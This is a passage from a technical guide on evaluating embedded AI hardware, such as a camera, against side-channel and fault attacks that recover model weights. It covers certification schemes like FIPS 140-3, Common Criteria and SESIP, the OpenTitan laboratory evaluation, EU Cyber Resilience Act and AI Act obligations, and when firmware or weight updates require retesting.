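The picture-class result is about three standard errors above the limit, so a repeat of the same test would probably fail too. The team can retrain the model and test again, or it can narrow what it promises, as in this record. It should not raise the limit to 20% after seeing the result, because any result could pass if the team were free to do that.

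The report should also give the number of weights sampled and the number recovered when a design passes, because readers can't work out the uncertainty from the word "pass" alone. If an attack recovers 3 of 100 sampled first-layer weights, for example, the true share of recoverable weights in that layer could be up to about 7.6%, at 95% confidence.

For a longer template, a team can use the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025). It lists what a report must contain under EUCC, the EU certification scheme based on the Common Criteria, including the version of every component, the test settings, assumptions about where the product will be used and, where relevant to users, threats that the product doesn't counter.

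### Fixed limits and estimates of attack effort

A certificate from an outside body can supply part of the evidence, but certification schemes measure side-channel security in two ways. FIPS 140-3 is the US standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that holds keys and encrypts data. ISO/IEC 17825 describes statistical tests for side-channel leakage from such modules, with a fixed limit much like TVLA's.

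Common Criteria is the international standard behind most smart-card certificates. In its vulnerability analysis, AVA_VAN, evaluators attack the product and rate how hard each successful attack was, using factors such as the time, expertise and equipment it took. AVA_VAN has five levels. CENELEC's *Cybersecurity requirements for tamper-resistant microprocessors and microcontrollers* (2026), a draft European standard, links levels 2 and 3 to attackers with low but non-negligible potential. For smart cards, CENELEC's *prEN 50764:2026* (2026) links level 4 to moderate potential and level 5 to high. The rating method in *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2025), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also covers samples with known secrets. The practice camera with known weights is one such sample.

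The two approaches can lead to opposite results for the same device. Suppose a camera reaches a $t$ of 6 with 100,000 traces, but the best attack needs 3 million traces to recover a weight. The camera fails a leakage test with a limit of 4.5, yet it meets a requirement to withstand attacks with 1 million traces. A fixed limit is quicker to apply, and two laboratories are more likely to agree on the result. An estimate of attack effort is more relevant to the release decision, but it depends on the evaluator's skill, and an evaluator who uses a weak attack will overestimate the product's security.

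According to Samwel, PQShield uses both approaches, with automatic leakage tests for FIPS 140-3 and attack estimates for Common Criteria. For hardware, the company targets FIPS 140-3 level 3 and AVA_VAN.2 at its middle security level, and FIPS 140-3 level 4 and AVA_VAN.5 at its highest. These are one company's product targets, so they don't show that a certificate under one scheme is equivalent to a particular level under the other.

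### Whether certificates cover weights and inputs

Two other schemes are for connected devices. SESIP adapts the Common Criteria approach to the chips and software platforms these devices run on. PSA Certified evaluates a chip's root of trust, the part that checks the firmware at start-up and protects keys.

| Scheme | What the laboratory examines | Model weights and users' inputs |
|---|---|---|
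| Common Criteria | Whatever the developer's security target describes | Covered only if the security target includes them |
| FIPS 140-3 with ISO/IEC 17825 | A cryptographic module and its keys | Not covered during inference |
| SESIP | The security functions claimed for a platform | Covered only if a claimed function protects them |
| PSA Certified | The root of trust, with physical attacks from Level 3 | Not normally covered during inference |

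A product with a certified chip can still leak its model. If the root of trust decrypts the weights and passes them to an ordinary accelerator, the certificate covers the key and perhaps the decryption, but not the multiplications that follow, which an attacker can target with correlation power analysis (CPA).

A company could write a Common Criteria security target, the document that defines the product and its security claims, and list the weights as an asset. It would have to start almost from nothing, because the EU scheme recommends no protection profile (a ready-made set of requirements for one type of product) for neural-network hardware. The recommended profiles cover products such as passports, payment terminals, tachographs and secure chips. The company and the laboratory would have to agree on which attacks to try and how to rate them.

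### An independent evaluation of OpenTitan's chip

The OpenTitan project aims for AVA_VAN.5, according to lowRISC. An outside laboratory, Fraunhofer AISEC, tested the finished chip together with Google and lowRISC, and describes the work in *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust*. The chip is already in Chromebooks, and Google plans to use it in its data centres.

The laboratory tested both early engineering samples and production chips. It tested the design in stages, with parts including the processor core, the memory and the cryptographic accelerators, and assumed a very strong attacker with physical access. The testers etched and milled the chips to expose the silicon. They used the faint light that working circuits emit to find the security-critical parts, and then applied side-channel and fault attacks. lowRISC supplied special test firmware. Few product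 teams could do all this testing themselves.

Fraunhofer AISEC describes OpenTitan's security model as robust and suitable for many uses, and reports improvements to the test framework. One aim was to identify vulnerabilities and ways to harden the chip, but the published account describes no individual flaw and gives no trace counts or success rates. It is good evidence that experienced testers examined the real chip but weak evidence about how much effort an attack would take, so a customer with a numerical requirement would need the detailed results. The laboratory site is certified at EAL7, the highest Common Criteria level, but that certificate does not cover the chip.

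An accelerator team could order a similar evaluation, with separate stages for the weight memory, the multipliers and the control logic. The team should agree beforehand that the report will give the number of traces and pulses used, because the release record must include those figures.

### EU law in December 2026

The main EU law for connected products is the Cyber Resilience Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024). Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents. Their other duties apply from 11 December 2027. Each camera that reaches the market before then is exempt from these unless someone substantially modifies it afterwards, but the exemption doesn't cover the design. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of official guidance published in July, explains that products developed before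 the date can still fall under the law. A company that releases its camera in June 2027 should therefore plan for compliance if it wants to keep selling it in 2028.

The manufacturer must assess the product's cybersecurity risks and use the result in design, production and maintenance. The assessment must consider the intended use, the conditions of use and how long people will keep the product. The manufacturer must also handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, unless the product's expected life is shorter, and keep the technical documentation for at least ten years. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

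The opening clause of the European Union's *Essential Cybersecurity Requirements* (2024) calls for "an appropriate level of cybersecurity based on the risks" and doesn't name physical attacks. Rules for specialised security hardware are more explicit. The European Union (2025) describes secure elements, which are chips for credentials and other sensitive data, as designed for at least AVA_VAN.4. CEN-CENELEC's *CRA Standards Unlocked* (2026) describes another category, hardware with a protective envelope, partly by its countermeasures against physical attacks. For an ordinary camera, whether physical attacks must be considered depends on the risk assessment. If strangers can easily reach the camera, the manufacturer would struggle to justify leaving an attacker with a probe out of that assessment.

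The manufacturer also can't accept a remaining leak just because a repair is expensive. SCHUTZWERK's *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026), a security-testing firm's reading of the July guidance, explains that neither cost nor the company's own tolerance for risk is enough to show that a risk is under control. A protected place of use can help show this if the protection is real and documented. The locked cabinets in the example might qualify, but a line in the manual asking homeowners to keep strangers away from the camera would not. The guidance isn't legally binding, but it shows how the European Commission interprets the law.

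A Common Criteria certificate may become one way to show compliance. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* timeline lists a legal act on this for the fourth quarter of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *CRA Standards Unlocked* (2025) warns that such a certificate may cover only part of a product, while the law covers the whole product throughout its life. A camera with a certified secure element would still need evidence for everything else.

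Article 15 of the EU's AI Act adds cybersecurity duties for embedded models that count as high-risk. It mentions attacks on confidentiality but not side channels or fault injection. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed these duties. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

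Under the amended text of the EU AI Act, AI used only for quality control or convenience is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. A camera that sorts finished parts is unlikely to be high-risk on that ground, but one that stops a machine when a hand comes near might be. A high-risk product that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 of the AI Act, provided its EU declaration of conformity demonstrates the required level of protection. The manufacturer can then use the same test evidence for both laws.

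### Which updates need new tests

Any update that changes the build can invalidate an old result, but repeating the full test each time would be wasteful. At 20 runs per second, the camera's full test takes more than 15 hours of recording. A team can choose between a full test, a reduced test and, for some changes, no test. A full test checks the whole requirement with newly trained attacks. A reduced test repeats the stored tests for old leaks and checks the parts of the requirement that the change could affect.

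| Change | Test | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Phone app or manual only | None | The device runs the same files on the same hardware |
| New compiler, identical compiled files | None | The device receives the same program |
| Firmware outside the network, with identical kernels | Reduced | Memory layout or interrupts may change |
| New weights, with the same layers, number format and kernels | Reduced | Class leakage and fault tolerance depend on the weights |
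| New compiler, different kernels or countermeasure code | Full | The compiler may have added a branch or undone a protection |
| Different quantisation or layers | Full | The arithmetic, memory layout and effect of faults all change |
| New FPGA build | Full | Placement can change the leakage even if the model is the same |
| New chip revision | Full | The circuit and the best probe position may have changed |

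For new weights, the reduced test should include the picture-class and fault tests. It needs 10,000 traces and, if 2% of pulses are effective, about 50,000 pulses. These take about 50 minutes to run, plus time for restarts and a new search for the most damaging pulse. The team can leave out the million-trace weight test because the same kernels process the new weights in the same way. This is not true if the weights are built into an FPGA circuit, since new weights then mean a new circuit, or if the update changes which layers the countermeasure protects.

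The compiler check takes little effort. The team compiles the same source code with the old and new compiler versions and compares the compiled files. If the files differ only outside the network and its countermeasures, a reduced test is enough.

Small changes can also add up. If each of five updates reduces the number of traces an attacker needs by 20%, an attack that once took 1 million traces takes about 328,000. Each step may look harmless, so the team should compare every release with the last fully tested build, not just the previous release. Under the EU certification scheme, too, several minor changes can together count as a major one and require re-evaluation.

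The same security fix can have different consequences under the two sets of EU rules. Draft guidance published by the European Commission in March 2026 says that security updates are generally not substantial modifications under the Cyber Resilience Act. But the certification scheme gives removing an exploitable vulnerability as an example of a major change. A company that replaces a leaky shuffle may therefore need a new evaluation to keep its certificate, even if the update is not a substantial modification under the Act.

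An ordinary update can require a new risk assessment. Under the draft guidance, manufacturers should consider whether an update lowers the effort or expertise an attack requires. If a new kernel cuts the number of traces an attack needs from 1 million to 50,000, the manufacturer has to reassess the risk, however small the code change was. According to Orrick's summary of the final guidance, manufacturers need not repeat tests for aspects that a modification doesn't affect. If the kernels and hardware are identical, that is good evidence that an old weight test still applies.

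An unchanged product can also need new tests, because attacks improve. Orrick notes that manufacturers must test regularly throughout the support period and can't repeat the same tests without checking for new threats. Stored traces can save much of the laboratory work. When researchers publish a better statistical attack, the team can first run it on the traces from the last full test. It needs new measurements only if the attack requires different inputs, a different probe or more traces than the team kept.
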